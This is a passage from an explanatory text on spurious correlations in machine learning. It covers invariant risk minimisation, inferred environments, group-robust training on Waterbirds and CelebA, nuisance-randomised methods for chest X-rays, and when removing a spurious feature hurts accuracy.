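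The two claims require different responses. A developer who doesn't know whether the metal token causes pneumonia can ask someone who knows how technicians take X-rays. But asking about the training images won't help if the developer hasn't decided which hospitals the model is for. Someone has to make that decision first.

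## What records of where the data came from can settle

A developer may already have useful side information in the dataset's own files, such as the hospital, camera or year behind each example. One extra column like this is enough to separate the two digit processes from the last section. The pooled pictures looked the same under both, but splitting them by environment reveals a difference in how often each cue agrees with the label:

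| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If shape causes the label: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| If shape causes the label: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| If colour causes the label: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| If colour causes the label: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The developer only has to count pictures. With 1,000 from each environment, the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of less than two points, so a gap of ten points is easy to detect.

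The count shows which relation is stable, but not which feature causes the label. In the last section's third process, a coin flip picked the label, which then determined both shape and colour. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, that process produces the same figures as the first process. So concluding that shape causes the label requires a further assumption, though a developer who only wants reliable predictions may not need that assumption.

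Developers often discard the record of where each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that data doesn't naturally come shuffled, but that developers commonly shuffle all the examples together before training. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled together digits from different writers. Shuffling makes the training and test sets more alike, but it erases the evidence of what stays the same from one writer to the next.

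### A predictor that is best everywhere

Counting works when someone has already listed the features. A photograph is only pixels, so a method has to find the features and check their stability at the same time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment. Let Φ turn an input into features, let *w* be a classifier that uses them, and let *R*ᵉ be the average error in environment *e*. IRM solves

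$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires that no other classifier using the same features do better in any single environment. Suppose that shape causes the label in the digit example. The best classifier using only colour gives odds of 4 to 1 in the first environment and 9 to 1 in the second, so no single colour classifier is best in both. The best classifier using only shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in both, which satisfies the constraint. A classifier using both cues fails because the weight on colour would have to change between environments. A classifier that ignores the picture also satisfies the constraint, so IRM minimises error as well.

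A feature can fail this test even if nothing about the feature itself has changed. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is σ², and the noise in $X_2$ has a variance of 1. The best prediction from both is

$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, so ordinary training would rely almost entirely on $X_2$, the effect. Only the prediction that uses $X_1$ alone has the same weight, 1, in both environments.

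The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice IRM uses a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2$$

Here Φ is the whole model and *w* is a single number that multiplies its output. The penalty is zero if slightly changing *w*, which makes the model a little more or less confident, would not reduce the error in any environment. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

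IRM did well on the coloured digits whether shape or colour was the intended feature. When shape was intended, it came fairly close to ignoring colour. In the original experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, IRM scored 66.9%, compared with 73.0% for a model given the digits in grey.

### Environments from dates and places

Often nobody has divided the data into environments, but the files contain a date, a location or some other detail. Lin and colleagues designed a method called ZIN to infer environments from such a record, *Z*. ZIN sorts the examples into *K* groups (two by default) using only *Z*. In each group, it compares the error of one shared classifier with the error of a classifier fitted to that group alone:

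$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w,\Phi)-R_k(w_k,\Phi)\big]$$

Here ρ is the rule for sorting the examples into groups, *R* is the error on all the examples, and *R*ₖ is the part of that error from group *k*. ZIN searches for the grouping that makes the gap between the classifiers largest, and for features that keep the gap small even under that grouping.

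Unlike EIIL, ZIN forms its groups without looking at the labels, but its success still depends on two conditions:

- For someone who already knows the invariant features, no grouping by *Z* helps to predict the label.
- For every spurious feature, some grouping by *Z* changes its relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that, given some technical assumptions, these conditions are enough for ZIN to select exactly the invariant features. They also prove that both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, ZIN leaves out some invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps a spurious one because that feature improves accuracy and incurs no penalty. The proofs cover selecting features from a list or combining them linearly, but not the general non-linear features that a deep network learns.

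The first condition rules out any *Z* that directly causes the label or results from it. This condition is defined in terms of the invariant features, which the developer doesn't yet know, so checking it requires some understanding of how the record relates to the label.

Lin and colleagues tried ZIN on three real datasets. In the first, they trained models to predict the prices of houses built between 1900 and 1950, then tested them on houses built in the following 50 years. With the year of construction as *Z*, ZIN had a mean squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training and 0.45 for IRM with hand-made ten-year periods.

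The second task was to tell whether celebrities were smiling, in photographs where smiling correlated with gender. ZIN had no gender labels but could use other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one annotation, no better than ordinary training, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, with environments based on gender, reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones", which may violate the first condition, since smiling raises the cheeks.

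The third task was to classify land cover, such as grassland, from satellite data, with Africa as the test domain. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, while ZIN scored 62.5% with climate records and 66.1% with latitude and longitude. Lin and colleagues explain that climate violates the first condition because it helps to predict what grows in a place. EIIL scored 64.8% without using any of these records, perhaps because its reference model happened to learn the spurious features.

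### How much the environments must differ

ZIN's second condition requires every spurious feature to vary, but small variations are hard to detect. If colour agreed with the label 84.5% of the time in one environment and 85.5% in the other, instead of 80% and 90%, the developer would need about 100 times as many pictures to detect the difference as reliably.

Zhou and colleagues, in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how the need for data depends on the diversity of the environments. For each spurious feature *j*, they take its average value in each environment among examples with the same invariant features. Let Δⱼ be the gap between the highest and lowest of these averages. Their measure of diversity is

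$$\gamma=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\Big]}$$

where the average runs over the values of the invariant features. In their linear model, γ is zero in the earlier case of ten hospitals that use the same token in the same way, where no amount of data is enough. When γ is above zero and the environments vary in enough directions, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

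$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions of the input, *k* is the number of invariant ones and |𝓔| is the number of environments. No method can reliably come close to the invariant features with fewer than half the critical number of examples, but with more than twice that number, the best possible method's error shrinks as more data are added. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed, while doubling the number of environments only halves it. Two hospitals with very different habits may therefore be more informative than several similar ones.

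Their experiments support this more clearly on synthetic data than on real data. When they raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6 on synthetic data, the share of invariant features that a method found rose from 20% to 100%. On coloured digits, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%, but ordinary training improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%. For the bird and celebrity photographs, their "high diversity" setting removed the bias that the environments had shared, and removing it would help any method.

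A large γ doesn't guarantee success either, because γ reflects only the largest gap, and another spurious feature might not vary at all. In this model, one needs more environments than spurious dimensions to be sure of exposing every spurious direction. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, had found the same threshold for IRM in a similar linear model. IRM's best solution uses only the invariant features when there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, it uses unstable features and has a lower training error than the solution the developer wants.

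This happens because unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose two measurements average 1 and 2 among sick patients at one hospital, and 2 and 1 at another. The averages for healthy patients are the negatives of these, and the scatter is the same everywhere. Each measurement's relation to the disease differs between the hospitals, but their sum averages 3 among the sick at both, so IRM would accept the sum. At a third hospital, where both measurements are negative among the sick, the sum would give the wrong diagnosis. The coloured-digit example avoids this problem because it has two environments and only one unstable cue.

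For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe an even worse solution. It uses the invariant features on almost all the training inputs and the unstable ones on inputs far from the training data. Its penalty is tiny, so the problem is hard to detect during training, but it can be wrong on nearly every input from a distant environment where the correlation reverses. They conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ordinary training in this setting. The proof shows that such a solution exists and is acceptable under IRM's objective, but not that training will find it.

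### When the search takes too long

Even with enough varied data, finding the invariant features may take too much computation. One can test every possible set of features, but the number of sets grows very quickly with the number of features. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 features out of 20, and more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 out of 1,000.

Zhou and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can find a hidden predictive pattern that involves only a few of many variables. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Under this assumption, they prove that there are datasets from which an exhaustive search could recover the invariant feature with a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm could. This can happen with only two environments, even if they differ substantially.

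The result depends on the assumption that this problem is hard. Well-known conjectures about finding hidden groups in random networks motivate that assumption but don't imply it. The result also concerns the worst case, and Zhou and colleagues list structures that make the search easier, such as spurious features whose correlations with the label visibly differ between environments. In the digit example, colour's correlation with the label is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, while shape's is 0.5 in both, so comparing the correlations is enough to identify colour as the spurious feature. On synthetic data designed to be difficult, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method to reach the same accuracy.

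### How invariance methods have performed

The best-known test of these methods, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), found almost no benefit. It compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to work in new domains, including IRM. The study used seven image datasets, gave every method the same tuning effort and trained 45,900 networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% in unseen domains and IRM 66.0%, and no method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point. Even on coloured digits, both scored about 52%, although IRM reached 70.2% when its settings were chosen using test-domain data.

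This is a good reason not to expect IRM to help by default, but it is weaker evidence about cases like the hospital X-rays. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all the datasets except the coloured digits, the domains differ in how the images look, but probably not in how an image relates to its label. One dataset, for instance, includes both photographs and cartoons. IRM is meant to correct for unstable correlations, and these datasets may contain few that matter.

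Some of the problems come from IRM itself. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, a 2021 paper, shows that a model trained with IRM's practical penalty can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems, and can then do worse in new environments than a model trained the ordinary way. The paper also shows that a predictor can be invariant across the true distributions but not across finite samples drawn from them.

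Later comparisons have mostly agreed with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), well-tuned ordinary training was also hard to beat on WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the 2020 test's protocol is flawed too. For example, many networks start from weights already trained on other images, which may resemble those in the test domain.

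Results were more mixed in a recent study of models that combine video, sound, text or sensor readings. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods, none of them IRM. They call the gains marginal, which fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. But in diagnosing motor faults, the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. The method with the highest average at recognising actions in kitchen videos from pictures and sound came last at diagnosing motor faults, so a developer could not have relied on one of these benchmarks to choose a method for the other.

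### What the recorded environments leave out

Even a method that works perfectly on the recorded environments relies on the assumption that any features that change in the test domain also changed between those environments. The changes in the test domain may be larger than those between the recorded environments. In the coloured digits, for example, colour's link to the label reverses in the test domain, but a model that has learned to ignore colour is unaffected. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions about the test domain untestable, and add that "only time can tell" whether a developer has chosen well.

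The assumption could fail for the chest tube. The tube's relation to a collapsed lung may hardly differ between hospitals. If so, recording the hospital for every X-ray would not lead IRM to discard the tube. Recording how long after arrival each patient had the X-ray might show that the relation is unstable, because few patients have a tube in the first few minutes. But the developer would have to suspect that treatment matters before thinking to record the time.

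## Clean test sets and practitioners' knowledge of the coming shift

A developer who already suspects a cue can check directly whether a model relies on it. The usual check is a clean test set, built so that the suspected cue no longer predicts the label. If the model scores much lower there than on an i.i.d. test set, it was probably using the cue. With grass as the suspected cue for cows, the developer has four main options:

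- balance the cue, by including as many cows on sand as on grass, and likewise for the other animals;
- erase it, by cutting out each animal and showing it on a blank background;
- randomise it, by pasting each animal onto the background of a randomly chosen photograph;
- collect photographs at a new site, where the cue may have a different relation to the label.

Editing photographs has side effects of its own. The Background Challenge is a collection of edited test images from a subset of ImageNet. Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, give these accuracies for an ordinarily trained network:

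| Background of the test images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 97.9% |
| From another image of the same class | 90.5% |
| Removed | 88.5% |
| From a randomly chosen image | 79.2% |

In the second row, the new background is still typical of the class, yet accuracy falls by 7.4 points. Much of that loss presumably comes from the pasting, which leaves odd edges and mismatched light. The 11.3-point gap between the two kinds of pasted image is a fairer measure of reliance on the background.

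Testing a model at a new site, like the Indiana hospitals in the X-ray study, changes many things at once, so it can reveal reliance on cues that nobody suspected. It doesn't identify those cues, though, and it can't detect reliance on a cue that works the same way at the old and new sites.

### Birds on borrowed backgrounds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset from two existing photograph collections, one of which includes an outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph from the other collection, showing either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest).

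The training set has 4,795 images, and its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. The other counts below are approximate and follow from the 95% match between birds and backgrounds:

| | On water | On land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,500 |

In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears over water and half over land. Sagawa and colleagues report the worst-group accuracy on this set, along with an average that weights each group by its share of the training data. An ordinarily trained network averaged 97.3% but scored only 60.0% in its worst group. The average could hardly reveal this problem, because waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a model that misclassified all the waterbirds on land in the test set could still average 98.8%.

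With group labels, a developer can train for the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks for the model θ whose highest average error ℓ in any group *g* is as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

A large network can fit every training image, and then no group has any training error left to reduce. Group DRO therefore worked best when something stopped the network from fitting the data perfectly:

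| Training on Waterbirds | Ordinary: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until the network fits every image | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training much worse for the rare group, because a network that can't fit every example fails to fit the ones that affect the average loss least.

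Labelling only some of the images may not be enough. In the Waterbirds experiments of *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), group DRO with partial labels did no better on the minority groups than ordinary training, which scored 60%. A method designed for missing labels beat group DRO with partial labels by 21 points, but scored 18 points below the 83% that group DRO reached with all the labels.

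### A clean score covers only the suspected cue

Sagawa and colleagues could build this test set only because they had already decided that the background was the cue to worry about. If most of the original waterbird photographs showed birds in flight, a model could identify waterbirds by their outstretched wings and still do well in all four groups, because pasting a bird onto a forest background doesn't change its pose. A good score on Waterbirds is therefore evidence that a model doesn't depend on the background, but little evidence about any other cue.

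Reducing a model's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another. In UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, both the background and a nearby object, such as a fireplug or a cow, predict the label. Arefin and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods that reduced reliance on one of these cues increased reliance on the other. If a method relied less on the background but more on the object, a test set that balanced only the background would show only the improvement.

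Testing a classifier with a cue erased can be misleading even when the developer suspects the right cue. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added an artificial pattern to a few training images of a single class. With some patterns, altering one to three images out of 50,000 or more was enough to make the network give that class a noticeably higher probability when the pattern appeared on test images. Accuracy on test images without the pattern hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when the researchers added the pattern to all of them. They mention a classifier trained on a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, which then rated anyone on pink as more likely to be Blair. Erasing the backgrounds would not reveal this, so a tester would have to put pink behind other people.

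Developers might hope to discover unsuspected cues by inspecting how a model reaches its answers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works, using models they had deliberately made defective. In sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

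They examined heatmaps, concept scores (which measure how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept), and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. Heatmaps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who knew to look for them, but were much less reliable for the blur. Heatmaps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even for models that ignored it.

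Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
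| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations helped somewhat. People who saw heatmaps or concept scores without a warning gave the defective model a median rating of 3, one point below the sound one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that received such ratings might well use the model anyway. The median fell below 3 only for people who had both a warning and concept scores, and the method can score only concepts that somebody has thought of.

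### Choosing settings with knowledge of the test domain

Information about the test domain can also enter through a method's settings, such as how long to train or how heavily to weight a penalty. Developers usually try several settings and keep the model that scores best on validation data. If those data resemble the training data, this favours models that use the spurious feature. If the validation data have group labels, developers can instead choose the model with the best worst-group accuracy. That choice depends on knowing the spurious feature, even if the training procedure never uses that knowledge.

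Arefin and colleagues compiled results that show how much this matters for recognising blond hair in CelebA. Learning from Failure is Nam and colleagues' two-network method. Just Train Twice trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first network misclassified.

| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
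| *Learning from Failure* | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.5% | 40.6% |

Ordinary training scored 47.7%, so without the labels both methods did worse than no correction. Their average accuracy was almost the same with or without the labels (85.1% in both cases for the first method, 88.1% and 88.0% for the second), so it would not have revealed the problem. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different earlier papers, but the gaps are very large.

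Arefin and colleagues propose CoBalT, a method designed to work without any group labels. It divides images into regions, sorts the regions into recurring "concepts" such as trees or water, and samples the training images so that concepts, and the classes within each concept, appear more evenly. Accuracy on the worst combination of class and concept can then be used to decide when to stop training. On CelebA, this stopping rule gave 89.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.1% when average validation accuracy was used instead. On Waterbirds, the average worked slightly better (90.6% against 89.0%), probably because the validation set is balanced, so its average already penalises reliance on the background. CoBalT also assumes that a spurious cue occupies its own region of the image, which is more plausible for a lake than for a person's gender.

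Sagawa and colleagues balanced that validation set on purpose and warn that a typical application wouldn't have a balanced one. If the set had been as skewed as the training set, about 14 of its roughly 1,200 images would have shown waterbirds on land, and a single mistake would have changed accuracy on that group by seven percentage points.

For Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, choosing settings is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, and a method that comes without a rule for it is incomplete. They compared three rules, each with its own assumption about the test domain:

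- Validating on held-out data from the training domains assumes that the test domain resembles them.
- Leaving out one training domain at a time, and validating on it, assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another.
- Validating on data from the test domain assumes access to it, which a developer usually lacks.

On the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation did worst under the second rule, scoring 36.3%, compared with 70.2% under the third. Across all seven datasets, it was one point behind ordinary training under the first rule and 0.3 points ahead under the third, so the choice of rule determined which method looked better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard the third rule as a valid way to compare methods. They ask researchers who use it to say so and to limit how often they consult the test domain.

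### Benchmarks that disagree

A practitioner choosing a method because it did well on other data has to decide which clean test set to trust. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods often differ from one benchmark to another. They looked at another team's published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, and scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

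They argue that a useful benchmark should meet three conditions. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. To define "similar", they measure how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels in the worst group}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels in the worst group}\mid\text{ordinary model})}$$

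A high *K* means the reweighted model, which is trained with more weight on rare groups, predicts the worst group's labels much better than the ordinary model does. *K* is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting didn't help. Some of the disagreement may therefore be because spurious correlation isn't the main difficulty in NICO++. A benchmark based on the same ImageNet subset as the Background Challenge met none of the three conditions.

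Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute *K* for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest value and use the method that does best there. They compared this on eight datasets with the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Following their advice gave higher worst-group accuracy on six datasets, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and lower accuracy on two, by 0.9 and 3.6 points. The mean gain across all eight was about a third of a point. The success on Waterbirds was rather easy, because the closest benchmark was a copy of Waterbirds that they had made with urban and rural backgrounds.

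The advice to look for a similar problem is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak. Computing *K* also requires group labels, so the practitioner must already have identified the cue.

### Methods that take a named nuisance

Practitioners can often name what is likely to change. A radiologist may know that the hospital is about to move its scanners between departments, and an ecologist may know that next year's photographs will come from a different season. Researchers call such a factor a nuisance if it affects the input and correlates with the label but is not what the model should predict. Naming the nuisance supplies information that the pooled data lack, by the theorem of Lin and colleagues. In the digit example, the same method would follow shape if colour were named as the nuisance, and colour if shape were named.

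Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, assume that each training example has an extra label *v* for the nuisance, such as land or water. The model doesn't need this label once it is in use. Their method gives each example a weight that depends on its label *y* and on *v*:

$$u(y,v)=\frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

Suppose that half the birds are waterbirds and that 90% of each kind appear on the matching background. Each matching combination makes up 45% of the data and gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Each mismatched combination makes up 5% and gets a weight of 5. In the weighted data, the background no longer predicts the bird.

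The weights would be enough with unlimited data, but when data is limited, a few heavily weighted images can sway the result. Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the network's representations of images to have the same distribution for every value of *v*. They prove that the best model for the weighted distribution has the same error no matter how the link between nuisance and label changes. If the representation determines the label, and the penalty leaves a difference of at most τ between the distributions of representations, then the error in any domain produced by such a change exceeds the error on the balanced distribution by at most 2τ.

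The proof assumes that neither the nuisance nor the label causes the other, that everything the label contributed to the image can be recovered from the image, and that every combination of label and nuisance occurs in training. If no cow in the training data stood on sand, for example, there would be no such images to give more weight to.

To test their method on medical images, they chose chest X-rays so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not, and named sex as the nuisance. On data where sex no longer predicted pneumonia, their method had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the weights alone and 0.62 for ordinary training. On data like the training set, the AUCs were 0.85, 0.86 and 0.71, in the same order. Ordinary training did worst even there, which is odd because the shortcut should have helped, but its results varied widely over the five runs.

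A single yes-or-no label can't describe everything that a scanner does to an image. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, let the nuisance be as complex as part of the image. For chest X-rays, they use the border outside the lungs, which can carry traces of the scanner but no signs of pneumonia. Their method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), has two steps:

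1. Estimate how well the border alone predicts the label, and weight the examples so that it no longer does.
2. Train on the weighted data to find a summary *r*(*x*) of the image that predicts the label as well as possible, but to which the nuisance *z* adds nothing.

The condition in the second step is that the label and the nuisance are independent once we know the summary:

$$y\perp z\mid r(x)$$

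The second step is necessary because some features mix the label with the nuisance. Suppose one measurement equals *y* − *z* plus noise and another equals *y* + *z* plus noise. Even when *z* doesn't predict *y*, a model may rely more on the less noisy measurement, and its predictions will then shift with *z*. Adding the two measurements cancels *z* and leaves only the label and noise, so their sum satisfies the condition.

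Puli and colleagues prove that if only the link between nuisance and label changes, a model based on such a summary never does worse than one that ignores the image and gives each label its overall probability. Of the summaries that satisfy the condition, the one most informative about the label in the randomised data is the best in all of these domains.

They tested NuRD on birds and on X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the images fitted the spurious pattern. In the test domain, only 10% did:

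| | Ordinary: as in training | Ordinary: reversed | NuRD: as in training | NuRD: reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, with the image border as nuisance | 91% | 66% | 85% | 83% |
| Pneumonia, with the area outside the lungs as nuisance | 89% | 37% | 75% | 61% |

Always giving the same answer would score 50% on either task, so ordinary training was worse than useless on the reversed X-rays.

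### What a wrong guess costs

If the shift never comes, NuRD is less accurate than the ordinary model by six percentage points on the birds and 14 on the X-rays. If a shift changes only the share of images that fit the pattern, each model's accuracy changes linearly with that share, so a milder shift would leave it between the model's two figures. The two X-ray models would then be equally accurate when about 60% of the images fit the pattern, and the two bird models when about 70% do. A developer who expects the scanners mostly to stay where they are would do better with the ordinary model.

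Naming an approximation of the spurious cue works much better than naming none. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, and added four irrelevant attributes such as "eyeglasses". Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it was given gender and 37.8% for ordinary training.

There is no such protection against a cue that nobody named. Puli and colleagues point out that departments within one hospital may use different scanners, that the datasets don't record which, and that a scanner alters the whole image. The border can stand in for the scanner only insofar as it shows the same alterations, which may partly explain why NuRD reached only 61% on the reversed X-rays.

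Naming the right factor may still not be enough if it later takes values absent from the training data. Both proofs cover changes in how often each nuisance value in the training data occurs with each label. They apply if a hospital moves its existing scanners from the emergency department to the outpatient clinic, but not if it buys a scanner whose images are unlike any in the training set. An ecologist who correctly expects winter photographs but has only summer ones to train on has no winter examples to weight.

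## Whether a spurious feature should be discarded

A model that ignores a feature loses accuracy if the feature stays reliable. In the shape-and-colour example, if colour still agrees with the label 85% of the time in the test domain, a model that ignores colour scores 75% instead of 85%. Some researchers accept such losses for the sake of safety and want models to ignore spurious features. Others want models to keep using them, but more carefully.

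### How removal can raise the error

Colour adds ten points here because shape is an imperfect cue. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Fereshte Khani gives this as one of two familiar reasons why removing a spurious feature can hurt. If an object is blurred, for example, the background helps to identify it. The other reason is that removal can damage the core features. For example, erasing signs of gender from a photograph of a weightlifter may erase the weights too.

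Khani and Liang (2021), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removing a spurious feature can raise the error even when neither reason applies. They assume that the label *y* is a number and that the core features determine both *y* and the spurious feature *s* exactly, by linear formulas. The spurious feature therefore adds no information, and removing it leaves the core features intact. They also assume that there are fewer training examples than features, so many models fit the data perfectly, and that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

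In one of their examples, the true rule is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃, and the spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = *z*₃ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2.

| | Fitted rule | Sum of squared weights | The same rule in core features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without *s* | 2*z*₁ | 4 | 2*z*₁ |
| With *s* | *z*₁ + *s* | 2 | 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃ |

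The model with *s* happens to get the weight of *z*₂ exactly right, but its weight for *z*₃ is off by 4. The model without *s* is off by 2 on both. Removing *s* therefore raises the error if the test data vary mostly in *z*₂ and lowers it if they vary mostly in *z*₃. (The paper's text has these two cases the wrong way round, but its figures imply this.)

The general condition has a simple form. Let *ŵ* be the weight that training gives to *s*. Let *w*\* be the weight that would give the lowest test error if one fitted the other weights around it in the same way. Removal raises the error exactly when

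$$0<\frac{\hat w}{w^*}<2$$

That is, the trained weight has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the ideal one. In the example, *ŵ* is 1, and *w*\* is 1 if only *z*₂ varies but −1 if only *z*₃ does. Khani and Liang prove that even if the dataset is balanced so that *s* is independent of the label in both training and test data, removing *s* can help or hurt, depending on the core features.

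They also trained small neural networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs to recognise lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. The network received the earrings as a separate input, which the researchers could leave out:

| | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
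| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earring feature lowered overall accuracy by one point, but would raise it by about four points if the four groups were equally common in the test domain. The experiment probably understates the effect of removing the feature completely, because the earrings were still visible in the photographs. In a similar experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew, which fits the theory's assumption that data are scarce.

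### Features that matter in some contexts only

Sometimes a model should use a feature for some inputs and ignore it for others. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, give the example of a self-driving car that can see how fast a car in the next lane is moving. If the other car slows down to turn left, a self-driving car going straight should not slow down too. But at a pedestrian crossing, the other car's braking may be the only sign of a pedestrian whom the self-driving car can't see. A model that always ignores the other car's speed is dangerous at the crossing, and one that always follows it may brake suddenly for no reason or run a red light.

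In their method, people mark which features matter in a fraction of the training examples, and a model learns to predict these marks for any input. A second model then learns the task while the method blanks out or adds noise to the features that the first model predicts don't matter for each input.

One test of the two-step method used a version of Waterbirds in which 5% of the birds were blurred and cropped, so the background was sometimes the best evidence available. Ordinary training scored 67% on the worst combination of bird, background and image quality. Group DRO, which trains for the worst group but was not given image quality, scored 60%. The two-step method reached 72.8% with marks on 10% of the training images, about the same as a version of group DRO that was given the quality of every image.

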